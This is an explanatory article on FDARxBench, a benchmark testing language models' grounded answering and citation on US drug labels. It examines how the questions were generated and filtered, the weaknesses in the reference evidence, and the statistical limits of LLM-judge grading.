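# Testing language models on questions answered from long regulatory documents: the case of drug labels

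## Drug labels and answering from a supplied document

Document-grounded question answering means answering a question from one given document. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, receives the document and the question together, and should base its answer only on the document, not on what it learned in training. An answer is grounded when the document supports every claim in it. Grounding matters most when the document has official force, as with a statute or the approved prescribing information for a medicine, because a plausible answer from memory may be out of date or apply to a different product.

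Researchers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. FDARxBench is a benchmark of 17,223 questions about 700 US drug labels. A team from Stanford University, the University of Washington and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released it in March 2026 and later revised it. Drug labels are a demanding test, partly because of their layout.

### What a label contains

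To FDA, a drug label is the official prescribing document for a medicine, not the sticker on the box. It is written mainly for doctors and pharmacists and can run past a hundred pages. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, requires 17 numbered sections in a fixed order. Section 1 covers what the drug treats, section 2 the dosage, section 4 who must not take it, section 12 the clinical pharmacology, and section 17 advice for patients. Manufacturers number any subsections they add to match the section, so individual warnings are numbered 5.1, 5.2 and so on.

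FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) introduced a summary, called the Highlights, and a contents list, both placed before the label's numbered sections. The Highlights normally fill no more than half a page. According to RAPS's *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory affairs, writers should condense the full text rather than copy it, and should follow each item with the number of the section it came from. The most important facts therefore appear in a label at least twice, in different words.

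FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), the current label for the narcolepsy drug Wakix (pitolisant), shows how repetitive a drug label can be. It gives the same adult starting dose, 8.9 mg once daily, in five separate subsections of the dosage section. One covers adults in general, and the others cover adults with liver impairment, adults with kidney impairment, adults taking certain interacting drugs, and adults with a genetic makeup that slows the drug's breakdown. The dosages differ only in the maximum, which is 35.6 mg a day for most adults and 17.8 mg for the four special groups.

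Missing sections are also normal, because the federal rule requires manufacturers to leave out any that clearly do not apply. The Wakix label, for example, has no section 9 (abuse and dependence) or section 15 (references). Many older medicines follow a different layout. If FDA approved a drug before mid-2001 and its maker has not since applied for a change such as a new use, the label has eleven unnumbered main headings, with dosage tenth, and does not need Highlights.

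Much of the hard data is in tables. The Wakix label lists 15 side effects in a table with one column for the drug and one for placebo. The entries for insomnia are 6% and 2%, and a reader needs the table's layout to know what those numbers refer to.

Manufacturers submit all this in a file format called Structured Product Labeling (SPL), which openFDA's *Structured Product Labeling* describes as a document markup standard. HL7, the standards body behind the format, explains in *Product SPL* that tags mark off each section, so a program can extract the part it needs while a person still sees ordinary paragraphs, lists and tables. Major sections also carry a code from a catalog of medical terms, such as 34068-7 for Dosage and Administration.

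However, the codes are too broad to identify individual facts. For *Information Extraction From FDA Drug Labeling to Enhance Product-Specific Guidance Assessment*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2021) wanted to collect every paragraph on how food changes a drug's absorption, but no code existed for it. In SPL files from DailyMed, a public library of labels, their software found 822 such paragraphs under their own heading in the section on pharmacokinetics (what the body does to a drug) and another 108 within the text on absorption. Some labels had no heading for this information, and a keyword search could not reliably find the relevant paragraphs, so the team trained a small language model to recognize them by meaning.

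It can also be unclear which text counts as the label. FDA's search tool FDALabel held 59,274 labels for prescription drugs and biological products in June 2026, but FDA warns users that a file there may differ from the latest approved version.

### What generic-drug assessors need from a label

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that FDA has already approved, and its maker generally has to show that the copy is bioequivalent to the original. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) gives the legal test, which requires that the rate and extent of absorption not differ significantly between the two. Studies usually compare the peak concentration in the blood (Cmax) and total exposure, measured as the area under the curve of concentration over time (AUC).

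For many drugs, FDA also publishes a product-specific guidance, a document that recommends which studies to run. The assessors who write these guidances draw heavily on the original drug's label. Shi and colleagues estimate that collecting facts from labels and other databases takes about half the effort of writing a guidance for an ordinary tablet.

A study's design can depend on one line of a drug label. In slides on an earlier draft of its bioequivalence guidance, FDA recommended testing ordinary oral drugs both with and without food, but only without food if the original drug's label has an instruction to take it on an empty stomach. An assessor who misses that line, or takes it from another product's label, may recommend the wrong study.

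A generic drug must carry the same label as the original, apart from permitted differences. FDA's *Generic Drugs* page gives package size and inactive ingredients as examples. The agency's Division of Labeling Review checks that the labels match.

Fluent summaries tend to leave out exact numbers. *Leveraging GPT-4 for Food Effect Summarization to Enhance Product-Specific Guidance Development* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and the then-new GPT-4 on summarizing food studies from FDA's review documents for 100 drugs. In its worked example, the cancer drug tepotinib, ChatGPT's first summary stated that food increases exposure and eases side effects such as diarrhea, and that patients should take the drug with food, but it gave no figures. Only after a second prompt requested the measurements by name did ChatGPT report that AUC rose 1.6-fold, Cmax doubled, and the typical time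 to the peak fell from 12 hours to 8. Three FDA assessors unanimously judged 85% of GPT-4's final summaries factually consistent with the food-effect text in the drugs' labels. That was a good result for 2023, but there was no way to tell in advance which summaries would fail to get unanimous approval.

This is why assessors want a source with every answer. They can check a dose in seconds if the model gives the section number, but otherwise they have to search the whole label, which is the work the model was supposed to save. They also need the model to say clearly when the answer is not in the label. Labels omit whatever does not apply, so "not in the label" is often the correct answer, and the assessor can then check another source instead of unknowingly putting a guess into a guidance.

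### The starting dose of Wakix

One question in FDARxBench is "What is the recommended starting dose of WAKIX for adult patients?" The reference answer used for grading is 8.9 mg once daily. The supporting evidence shown with it is a sentence that gives the adult starting dose as 8.9 mg once daily, with an increase after seven days to a maximum of 17.8 mg.

The answer is right, but the sentence stored as evidence applies only to people who break the drug down slowly. It appears almost word for word in subsection 2.6 of Harmony Biosciences' *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), the June 2025 version of the Wakix label. Subsection 2.1 gives the dose for adults in general, with a maximum of 35.6 mg. Anyone who relied on the stored sentence to answer a follow-up question about the maximum dose would state half the correct maximum for most adults.

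By February 2026 the numbering had also changed. A new subsection on genetic testing had moved the general adult dose to subsection 2.2 and the advice for slow metabolizers to 2.7. An answer and its source are correct only for a given version of a label. For that reason, FDARxBench uses a fixed snapshot of its 700 labels.

A model can fail even this simple question in three ways:

- It can give a wrong answer, for example 4.45 mg, which is the starting dose for children.
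- It can give the right answer without support, replying 8.9 mg but citing a passage about something else, or none. The model may have remembered the number from training, and an assessor has no way to tell that from reading.
- It can reply that the label contains no starting dose. This is a false refusal, since the document does answer the question.

If a test counted only correct answers, the unsupported 8.9 mg would pass, and the false refusal would count the same as a wrong dose. A test of grounding has to score the answer, the citation and the refusal separately.

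### Tokens, precision and recall

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 100 tokens is roughly 75 words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, counting the document, the question and the answer. The labels in FDARxBench average about 7,700 tokens, or somewhat under 6,000 words. Current models have windows of at least tens of thousands of tokens, and some reach a million, so the whole of an average label fits.

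For citations, the makers cut each label at its section headings into numbered passages and recorded which of them each question came from. Those are the gold passages. Precision is the share of the passages a model cites that are gold. Recall is the share of the gold passages that the model cites. F1 combines the two into one score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

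Suppose a question has two gold passages and a model cites three passages, only one of which is gold. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. F1 penalizes citing everything, which lowers precision, and citing only the most likely passage when the answer needs two, which lowers recall.

But the score is reliable only if the gold passages are well chosen. If the gold passage for the Wakix question contains only the advice for slow metabolizers, a model scores 0 for citing the general adult dose, even though that is the better source.

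Precision and recall also apply to refusals, where precision is the share of a model's refusals that were justified and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it refused.

### The make-up of FDARxBench

Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering at Stanford, presented the benchmark at an FDA event on March 12, 2026. The announcement of his talk, FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), describes the benchmark as joint work with the agency's Office of Generic Drugs to measure how accurately models extract information from labels. Its developers intend it for testing models, not as a source of medical advice or a substitute for expert judgment.

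The 700 labels are a random sample from FDALabel, excluding inhaled and topical products because the main interest was drugs taken by mouth. The pool is described as prescription drugs, but the 50 questions that FDA experts reviewed for relevance include several on over-the-counter products, such as Allegra Allergy and Plan B One-Step, whose labels use the much simpler Drug Facts format. If many such labels are among the 700, the average of 7,700 tokens understates the length of a typical prescription label.

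The benchmark also excludes the Highlights from the text that models search, and it omits tables that did not convert cleanly to plain text. It therefore mostly tests how well models read prose, and is a weaker test of reading tables, where labels put many of their numbers.

The questions fall into three types, and the models answer them under several reading conditions, from no document at all to the whole label.

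| Type | Where the answer is | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | In one section | 9,888 | 57% | The starting dose of Wakix for adults |
| Multi-hop | Spread over two sections | 3,400 | 20% | The peak blood level after 10 mg of dextroamphetamine solution, compared with the strength on sale |
| Unanswerable | Not in the label | 3,935 | 23% | How to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, in patients taking a product called New Day |

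FDARxBench tests ten models. Five are proprietary: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. The other five have open weights, so anyone can download and run them: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Ministral 3 14B from Mistral, and Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the newest of the ten, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. A model's low score on FDARxBench may therefore no longer hold for its successors.

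## How the questions are written and checked

FDARxBench used a language model to write most of its questions, rules and further language-model checks to discard bad ones, and FDA reviewers to rate a small sample. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the model-generated questions and, unless the paper states otherwise, also ran the language-model checks.

### From label to question

The developers' software stores each passage with its section title, section code and position in the label, so a citation can point to it. The software merges very short fragments, such as single bullet points, with their neighbors. The 700 labels yield tens of thousands of passages.

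Some factual questions come from the label's Highlights. The developers use a heading there to choose a ready-made question, such as "What is {drug} used to treat?" for Indications and Usage, and take the evidence from the matching full section. For wider coverage, they also have GPT-4o-mini write several questions with answers for each passage of the label. They instruct it to use only facts in the passage, to keep answers to two sentences or a short list, and to write questions useful for bioequivalence work. Multi-hop questions come from two passages at once. For unanswerable questions, the developers fill a template with a medical term that the label never mentions.

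FDA label reviewers annotated a first batch of questions, and the developers turned their comments into instructions for the prompts and filters.

GPT-4o-mini writes each factual question from a single passage, so it cannot check whether another part of the label answers the question better. That probably explains the faulty evidence for the Wakix question. The passage on slow metabolizers has an entry that begins "Adult Patients", and the question includes the word "adult" but doesn't mention slow metabolism.

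### Rules first, then language models

Simple rules remove the worst candidates:

- The question must name the drug and run to between 10 and 200 characters.
- The answer must run to between 5 and 600 characters.
- The word overlap between the answer and the passage must be at least 0.10.
- A multi-hop question must not simply join two unrelated questions with "and", and its answer must overlap with both passages.

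The overlap rule is very loose. If the developers measure overlap as a share of the answer's words, a 20-word answer passes if it shares two words with the passage, and those could be "the" and "of". The rule catches answers that have nothing to do with the passage, but it doesn't catch a wrong dose.

LLM judges, which are language models prompted to accept or reject each candidate, do this check. One judge assigns the question to one of nine label topics, such as dosage or drug interactions, or to none, and rates its relevance to bioequivalence review. A second checks whether the answer is correct using only the passage, and copies out the sentence that supports it. The third should reject a question that gives away its own answer, mentions a dose or patient group missing from the passage, or is too vague or trivial.

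For a factual question, the correctness judge receives only the passage that the writer received. That passage supports the answer of 8.9 mg, so the judge could not have caught the Wakix mistake.

A different check, used in *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026), might have worked. The paper presents 55,352 machine-written questions on patents for chemical formulations such as drugs, cosmetics and coatings. After one model wrote a question, another model received it with three passages in random order and had to pick the one that answered it. If it picked the wrong passage, Venugopal and colleagues threw the question out. The three passages came from different patents, but the same check with several passages from one drug label would flag questions that more than one subsection can answer.

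### What FDA reviewers thought of the questions

For the revised version of the FDARxBench paper, three FDA reviewers rated the relevance of 50 questions. Any two of them agreed 88% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the developers also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers' kappa was 0.72, which implies a chance agreement of about 57%. By the usual conventions that is good agreement, so experts can judge relevance to FDA's work fairly consistently.

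Kappa is not very informative when almost all ratings are the same. The formulation scientists who checked Venugopal and colleagues' questions agreed on 90% of overlapping judgments, but nearly all the judgments were positive, so the team did not rely on kappa. The FDA ratings are more varied. A table of 50 expert ratings published with FDARxBench has 21 questions marked relevant, 12 partially relevant and 17 irrelevant.

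The developers balanced the sample across topics and relevance levels, so although a third of its questions are irrelevant, the same is not necessarily true of the full benchmark. About half of the 17 irrelevant questions also look deliberately unanswerable. One, about how often to check INR (a measure of blood clotting) in dialysis patients who take Allegra Allergy, was included because INR has nothing to do with that product.

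Judging by the other ratings, assessors would keep "What is the absolute bioavailability of JESDUVROQ (daprodustat)?", which asks what share of a dose reaches the bloodstream. They would reject a question about how well the contraceptive Layolis Fe prevents pregnancy and how many women left the trial because of side effects. Both questions ask for the kind of number that labels contain, but the second asks about clinical trial results, which the reviewer considered irrelevant.

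Many of the partially relevant questions are only useful in part. For example, one asks why raloxifene tablets must stay at room temperature despite being contraindicated in pregnancy. The pregnancy warning matters, but it is unrelated to storage. A relevant question can still be flawed. The reviewer accepted a question about the primary indication for Epzicom "in the treatment of HIV-1 infection", but noted that the question contains its own answer.

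The description of the benchmark changed from "expert curated" in the paper's first version, from March 2026, to "expert-guided" in the revised version. The new term is more accurate because experts shaped the prompts and filters but rated only 50 questions for relevance, about 0.3% of the total.

### How well the filters agree with people

The developers also compared the filters' decisions with human ratings. In the table below, precision is the share of questions accepted by a filter that people also accepted, and recall is the share of questions accepted by people that the filter also accepted. A single FDA assessor rated relevance. Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science and biomedical data science rated correctness and quality, and the table uses their consensus.

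| Filter | Question type | Questions | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (first version) | All | 50 | 70% | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Correctness | Factual | 19 | 68% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Correctness | Multi-hop | 20 | 55% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Correctness | Unanswerable | 10 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Quality | Factual | 20 | 40% | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quality | Multi-hop | 20 | 70% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

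The relevance filter's precision fell from 0.968 in the first version to 0.756 in the revision, where the FDA reviewers judged about one in four of the questions it passed as relevant to be irrelevant. The filter may not have changed, since stricter human ratings alone would lower its precision. The first version's figures suggest that its assessor accepted 44 of the 50 questions, whereas the published table of ratings has only 33 that are even partially relevant.

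The developers say they tuned the filters for precision because they would rather lose a good question than admit a bad one. The correctness filter for factual questions fits that aim, as it kept only 9 of the 14 answers that people accepted and 1 of the 5 that they rejected.

The perfect precision on multi-hop answers is much weaker evidence. People rejected only one of those 20 answers, and the filter accepted ten. Ten answers picked at random would have had a 50% chance of leaving out the rejected one and also scoring 1.00.

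The quality filter does worst, and the reason lies in how precision works. It depends on how many good questions there were to begin with:

precision = g × k / (g × k + (1 − g) × b)

Here g is the share of candidates that are good, k is the share of good candidates the filter keeps, and b is the share of bad candidates it keeps. If "good" is the positive label, as the other figures suggest, the annotators approved 16 of the 20 factual questions. The filter kept 5 of those 16 (31%) and 1 of the 4 bad ones (25%). Its precision is 0.83, only slightly above the 0.80 that accepting every question would have given.

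The annotators approved only 4 of the 20 multi-hop questions. The filter kept 2 of these 4 good questions and again kept a quarter of the bad ones, 4 of 16. Precision drops to 0.33 because most candidates were bad. A stricter filter does not necessarily raise precision. If k and b fall in proportion, precision stays the same and the benchmark gets smaller.

These samples are so small that a precision of 2 out of 6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 10% to 70%. But disagreement among the annotators does not explain the filter's poor result on factual questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% to 90% of those questions, while the filter matched the annotators' consensus on 40%. On the 14 factual questions where all three annotators agreed, the filter matched them on only 36%.

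Other work also suggests that models are poor judges of question quality. *ExpertGenQA* (2025) used a reward model, a model trained to score text according to human preferences, to compare questions written by experts with questions written by machines. Rephrasing the machine-written questions to sound human, without changing their content, raised their scores sharply, above those of the experts' questions. A model whose scores depend on style could easily approve a fluent question that makes no clinical sense.

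### The risks of machine-written questions

A model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. This helps keyword search, which finds passages by matching words. In FormBench, BM25, a standard keyword method, beat all but one of ten neural search systems, which compare texts by meaning. When Venugopal and colleagues reworded the questions to share fewer words with the passages, BM25's score fell by 77%, while the neural systems' scores fell by 43% to 52%. FDARxBench also tests BM25 on machine-written questions, so its BM25 scores are probably too high.

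Real users also ask different questions from the ones machines write. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 machine-written questions about a Warsaw university faculty with 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. The machine-written questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical student question was "Session end date?" Of the students' questions, 49% did not match any single document in the collection, whereas every machine-written question did.

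The choice of questions affected which system looked best. On machine-written questions, the correct source was among the top five search results 82% to 90% of the time, and a system that added BM25 to neural search came first. On the 165 student questions that had a known source, the rate was 53% to 55% for every system, and adding BM25 slowed searches without improving results.

FDA assessors probably ask longer and more exact questions than students looking for exam dates. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that machine-written questions were generally more specific and technical than human ones in three of four datasets, but the exception shows that this depends on who writes the human questions and why. FDARxBench has no questions that assessors asked in their own work, so it is unclear how well its scores predict how models would do on that work. A few hundred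 such questions would help to find out.

Machine-written reference answers can also be too narrow. The model that writes them draws on one or two passages and keeps each answer short, while a model that reads the whole label may find more. For example, when asked how to dose Wakix, the second model might correctly add that the maximum dose is lower for patients with kidney impairment. If the reference answer lacks that detail, a grader that compares the two may treat it as an unsupported claim and score the more thorough answer below a shorter one.

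Finally, GPT-4o-mini is also one of the tested models, so it answers questions that it wrote itself. In the gold-passage condition, where a model sees only the passages behind the question, it has the best score on multi-hop questions, which is surprising for a small model compared with much stronger ones. Its answers are also the closest in wording to the reference answers. It scores 0.50 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of words shared in the same order, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models read the whole label instead of just the passages GPT-4o-mini saw when writing the questions, it drops to 0.32, slightly behind two of the open-weight models.

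This pattern fits the findings of Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Silencer*. They had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and then take them. They divided each model's score by the average for all seven, and compared this ratio with the same ratio on tests written by people. Models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

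Yuan and colleagues attribute most of a model's advantage on a test it wrote to wrong reference answers (67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding), and the rest to topics and style that suit the model. A model that makes a mistake when writing a reference answer often repeats it when taking the test, and the mistake then counts as correct because it matches the reference. In FDARxBench, if GPT-4o-mini misread a passage when writing an answer, the error would help its own score and hurt the score of every model that read the passage correctly.

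The advantage grows if the same model also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English. When Claude wrote the test texts and an independent program scored the translations, Claude ranked about 0.09 places higher than on its rivals' tests. When Claude also graded the translations, the advantage was 0.55 places. Each of the three models ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

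FDARxBench avoids that combination because GPT-5.1 grades the answers. The translation results came from languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues found that models' writing habits matter much less in languages with plenty of it, so for English drug labels, shared mistakes are a bigger worry than shared style. Large gaps between other models should still be informative, but GPT-4o-mini's multi-hop score in the gold-passage condition is not good evidence that it reads better than newer models. Having a different model write a few hundred of the questions would show how much of GPT-4o-mini's lead comes from answering questions it wrote.

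### Fresh questions or a frozen set

Once a benchmark's questions are online, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. This is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score without making it better at reading labels. The labels are public too, so a model may have learned many of the answers in training even if the questions weren't in its training data.

Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *BioPulse-QA*, a benchmark from Yale, by using new documents. They took 162 drug labels, clinical trial reports and treatment guidelines published between January 2024 and February 2025. They put the tested models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, at December 2023. Their software can collect newer documents and generate new questions in periodic updates, which they call pulses.

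GPT-4o wrote the questions and, with a separate prompt, the answers. Clinical experts then corrected wrong or incomplete answers. The paper says in one place that they reviewed every question and answer, and in another that they reviewed a subset. Either way, people checked a much larger share of the questions and answers than in FDARxBench.

GPT-4o also took the test, but showed no obvious advantage from having written it. On drug-label questions whose answers appear directly in the text, it scored 0.78 on an F1 measure of overlap with the reference answer, while OpenAI's o1 scored 0.88. o1 is a stronger model, so GPT-4o may still have had some advantage. But if any such advantage comes mostly from shared mistakes, having experts correct the reference answers should remove much of it.

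The set is much smaller than FDARxBench, and less varied than its size suggests. It has 928 questions on 58 drug labels, or 16 for each label. Six of the 16 are original questions, and the other ten are variants, for example with typing errors, different wording or a patient of another age. Typing errors changed no model's score on drug labels, but rewording cut o1's from 0.91 to 0.825, a weakness that a test with one wording per question, such as FDARxBench, would miss. Rewording changed the scores of the other three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.02 or less.

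A label revised in 2024 can repeat text that has been online for a decade. One of the Yale team's examples is the label for the leukemia drug Iclusig, which the FDA first approved in 2012. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully exclude contamination, because medical knowledge builds up over many years.

Each update to the questions needs new expert review, and scores from different updates are not comparable unless someone reruns the older models. A frozen set gives every model the same questions, but it gradually stops matching the labels in use because FDA updates the data in FDALabel every week.

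The two approaches work best together. Developers can compare models on the frozen set and use a small, expert-checked set of new questions to see whether the models score similarly. The best new questions are about facts that changed between two versions of a label, such as a dose or a warning. If a model receives the new version but gives the old answer, it is probably answering from memory.

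## How answers and citations are graded

FDARxBench scores each answer in two parts. A language model compares the answer with the reference answer, and a formula compares the passages the tested model cites with the gold passages. Both methods make mistakes, mostly by rejecting good answers and citations.

### Why counting shared words fails

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to count the words it shares with the reference answer. ROUGE-L does this by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

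ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared sequence / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The reference answer to the Wakix question is "The recommended starting dose is 8.9 mg once daily", which is nine words if each number counts as one. An answer that wrongly gives the children's dose, "The recommended starting dose is 4.45 mg once daily", shares eight of those words and scores 16/18, or 0.89. "Begin with 8.9 mg each day" is correct, but it shares only "8.9 mg" and scores 4/15, or 0.27.

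ROUGE can also miss errors about which patients a dose is for. Many doses depend on eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, and a label may set one dose for "eGFR < 45". Common ROUGE software discards symbols, so an answer with ">" in place of "<" would lose no points for naming the opposite group of patients.

The benchmark's own results show that these scores are a poor measure of correctness. When models read only the gold passages, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 14B are almost equally accurate on factual questions (0.777 and 0.776), but Llama scores 0.33 on BLEU, another word-overlap measure, and Ministral scores 0.16. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports word overlap only alongside grades from an LLM judge.

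### The three grades

The judge is GPT-5.1. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the label, and it picks one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the answer contains all the clinically important information in the reference that bears on the question, and contradicts none of it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference, leaves out a major element, or adds a specific clinical fact that the reference does not support and that could affect treatment.
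- **Not attempted:** the answer does not give the information, but invents nothing either.

The judge's instructions include a worked example about saxagliptin, a diabetes drug. The question asks for the dose in patients with an eGFR below 45, and the reference answer is 2.5 mg once daily, including for patients with moderate or severe kidney impairment or end-stage kidney disease. An answer with that dose and those patients is graded correct. "Use the standard 5 mg once daily dose regardless of renal function" is graded incorrect because it gets both the dose and the patients wrong. If the model answers that it is unsure of the dose, the question counts as not attempted.

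The third grade, "not attempted", can be too lenient. In another example, the reference lists five groups of patients who must not take potassium citrate. Under the instructions, a reply that the label "does not clearly specify" these patients is graded as not attempted. This reply is false, and an assessor who believed it would miss all five warnings. The accuracy score does not distinguish it from a wrong dose, since both get no credit.

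The rule against added facts is probably more harmful, because the judge cannot check answers against the label and so cannot distinguish a correct extra detail from an invented one. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize answers that are more complete than the reference. Giving the judge the relevant part of the label would reduce the problem.

GPT-5.1 is also one of the ten tested models, so it grades its own answers and those of its successor, GPT-5.2. Models tend to favor their own output. The results show no obvious sign of this, since GPT-5.1 gave Claude Opus 4.6 a higher factual score than it gave itself when both read the whole label. But favoritism could still have made Claude's lead look smaller than it is, and only a second judge from another company would show whether it did.

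### How often GPT-5.1 agrees with people

Three annotators graded 19 factual and 15 multi-hop answers using the same rubric. The published rates imply the following counts, where "people" means the annotators' consensus.

| | Factual | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by people and GPT-5.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Accepted by GPT-5.1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Accepted by people only | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected by both | 7 | 7 |
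| Precision of GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Recall of GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.1 grades factual answers more strictly than people do. It rejected a third of the answers that people accepted, and accepted none that they rejected. The benchmark's accuracy scores are therefore probably too low.

Most of GPT-5.1's disagreements with the annotators on factual answers were over borderline cases. It differed from them on one of the 15 factual answers that all three graded the same way. The annotators disagreed among themselves about the other three factual answers that it wrongly rejected. Multi-hop answers were harder for both the annotators and GPT-5.1 to grade. Pairs of annotators agreed on 50% to 88% of them, compared with 80% to 85% of factual answers, and GPT-5.1 differed from the annotators on two of the eight multi-hop answers where all three agreed.

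### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's precision and recall are known, a simple formula can correct the accuracy it reports:

corrected accuracy = observed accuracy × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the wrong answers that the judge accepted. Dividing by recall adds back the right answers that it rejected.

With so few graded answers, the correction can produce impossible accuracies, as it does for GPT-5.1's own factual scores. When GPT-5.1 reads the whole label, its observed accuracy is 0.546, and the correction gives 0.546 × 1.00 / 0.667 = 0.82. When it reads only the gold passages, its observed accuracy is 0.810, and the same correction gives 1.21, which is above the maximum possible accuracy of 1.

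The recall figure of 0.67 must be wrong for the gold-passage answers. If a judge accepts only right answers and accepts 81% of all answers, its recall (the share of right answers it accepts) must be at least 0.81. The 0.67 comes from only 12 answers that people accepted, of which the judge accepted eight. That result is compatible with a true recall from about 0.39 to 0.86. With a recall of 0.86, the corrected scores would be 0.63 for the whole label and 0.94 for the gold passages, both of which are possible.

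Chance may not be the only reason. A model that reads the whole label can add more facts that are missing from the reference answer, so GPT-5.1 may reject more of its answers. Recall would then differ between the two conditions, and no single figure could correct both. Either way, 0.82 looks plausible but is no more trustworthy than 1.21. The sample is enough to conclude that GPT-5.1 grades too strictly, but not to estimate how much it understates accuracy.

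The formula has another weakness. As with the question filters, precision varies with the share of good items, so a figure from one set of answers may not apply to another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use specificity instead, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects:

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

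The two formulas give the same result for factual questions, because GPT-5.1 rejected every wrong answer. For multi-hop questions, the first formula corrects GPT-5.1's observed accuracy with the whole label from 0.461 to 0.65, while the second corrects it to 0.75 using the same 15 graded answers.

Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in measuring the judge's accuracy. With FDARxBench's counts, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's factual accuracy with the whole label runs from about 0.51 to 1, which includes the uncorrected score. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 answers graded by people. A smaller sample may not be enough. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 validation examples for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could still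 be anywhere from −0.15 to +0.20.

Comparing models is harder still, because a judge may be stricter with one model's answers than with another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by adding recall and specificity and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 as a judge when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B. When a judge's reliability varies this much, applying the same correction to both models' scores can make the weaker model look better, as happened in Fiedler's case study.

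Correcting FDARxBench's accuracy scores would therefore require a few hundred human grades, spread over several models and reading conditions. Until those grades are collected, gaps between models are informative only if they are much larger than one or two hundredths.

### Scoring citations

Citation scoring needs no judge. The F1 formula from the first section can also be written with counts:

F1 = 2 × gold passages cited / (all passages cited + all gold passages)

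The multi-hop question about dextroamphetamine has two gold passages, one with the peak blood level and one with the strength on sale. Suppose one model cites both, along with two irrelevant passages. Its F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. A second model cites only the passage on the blood level and has the same F1, 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, even though it left out half the evidence. Xiong and colleagues think missing evidence is often more harmful than extra citations, so recall is worth reporting separately.

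The table shows each model's average citation F1 when it read the whole label.

| Model | Factual | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.528 | 0.383 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.525 | 0.433 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.520 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.508 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.500 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.497 | 0.378 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.458 | 0.333 |
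| Ministral 3 14B | 0.439 | 0.328 |

The best scores are 0.53 for factual questions and 0.46 for multi-hop questions. On factual questions, the top five models score within 0.01 of each other, although they differ greatly in size and ability. One likely reason is that the gold passages limit how high any model can score.

Drug labels repeat facts, but the benchmark usually counts only one location as gold, so a model can score 0 for citing another valid one. A model can also lose points by following the instruction to include every relevant passage. For example, the Wakix starting dose appears in five subsections. If only one is gold, a model that cites all five scores 2 × 1 / (5 + 1) = 0.33.

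Some questions have the opposite problem. Multi-hop questions have two gold passages and most factual questions have one, but the number varies so much that a few questions must have many more. These are probably the questions based on the Highlights, where the evidence is a whole section of the label. If such a section has ten passages and a model cites only the one with the answer, the model's F1 is 0.18.

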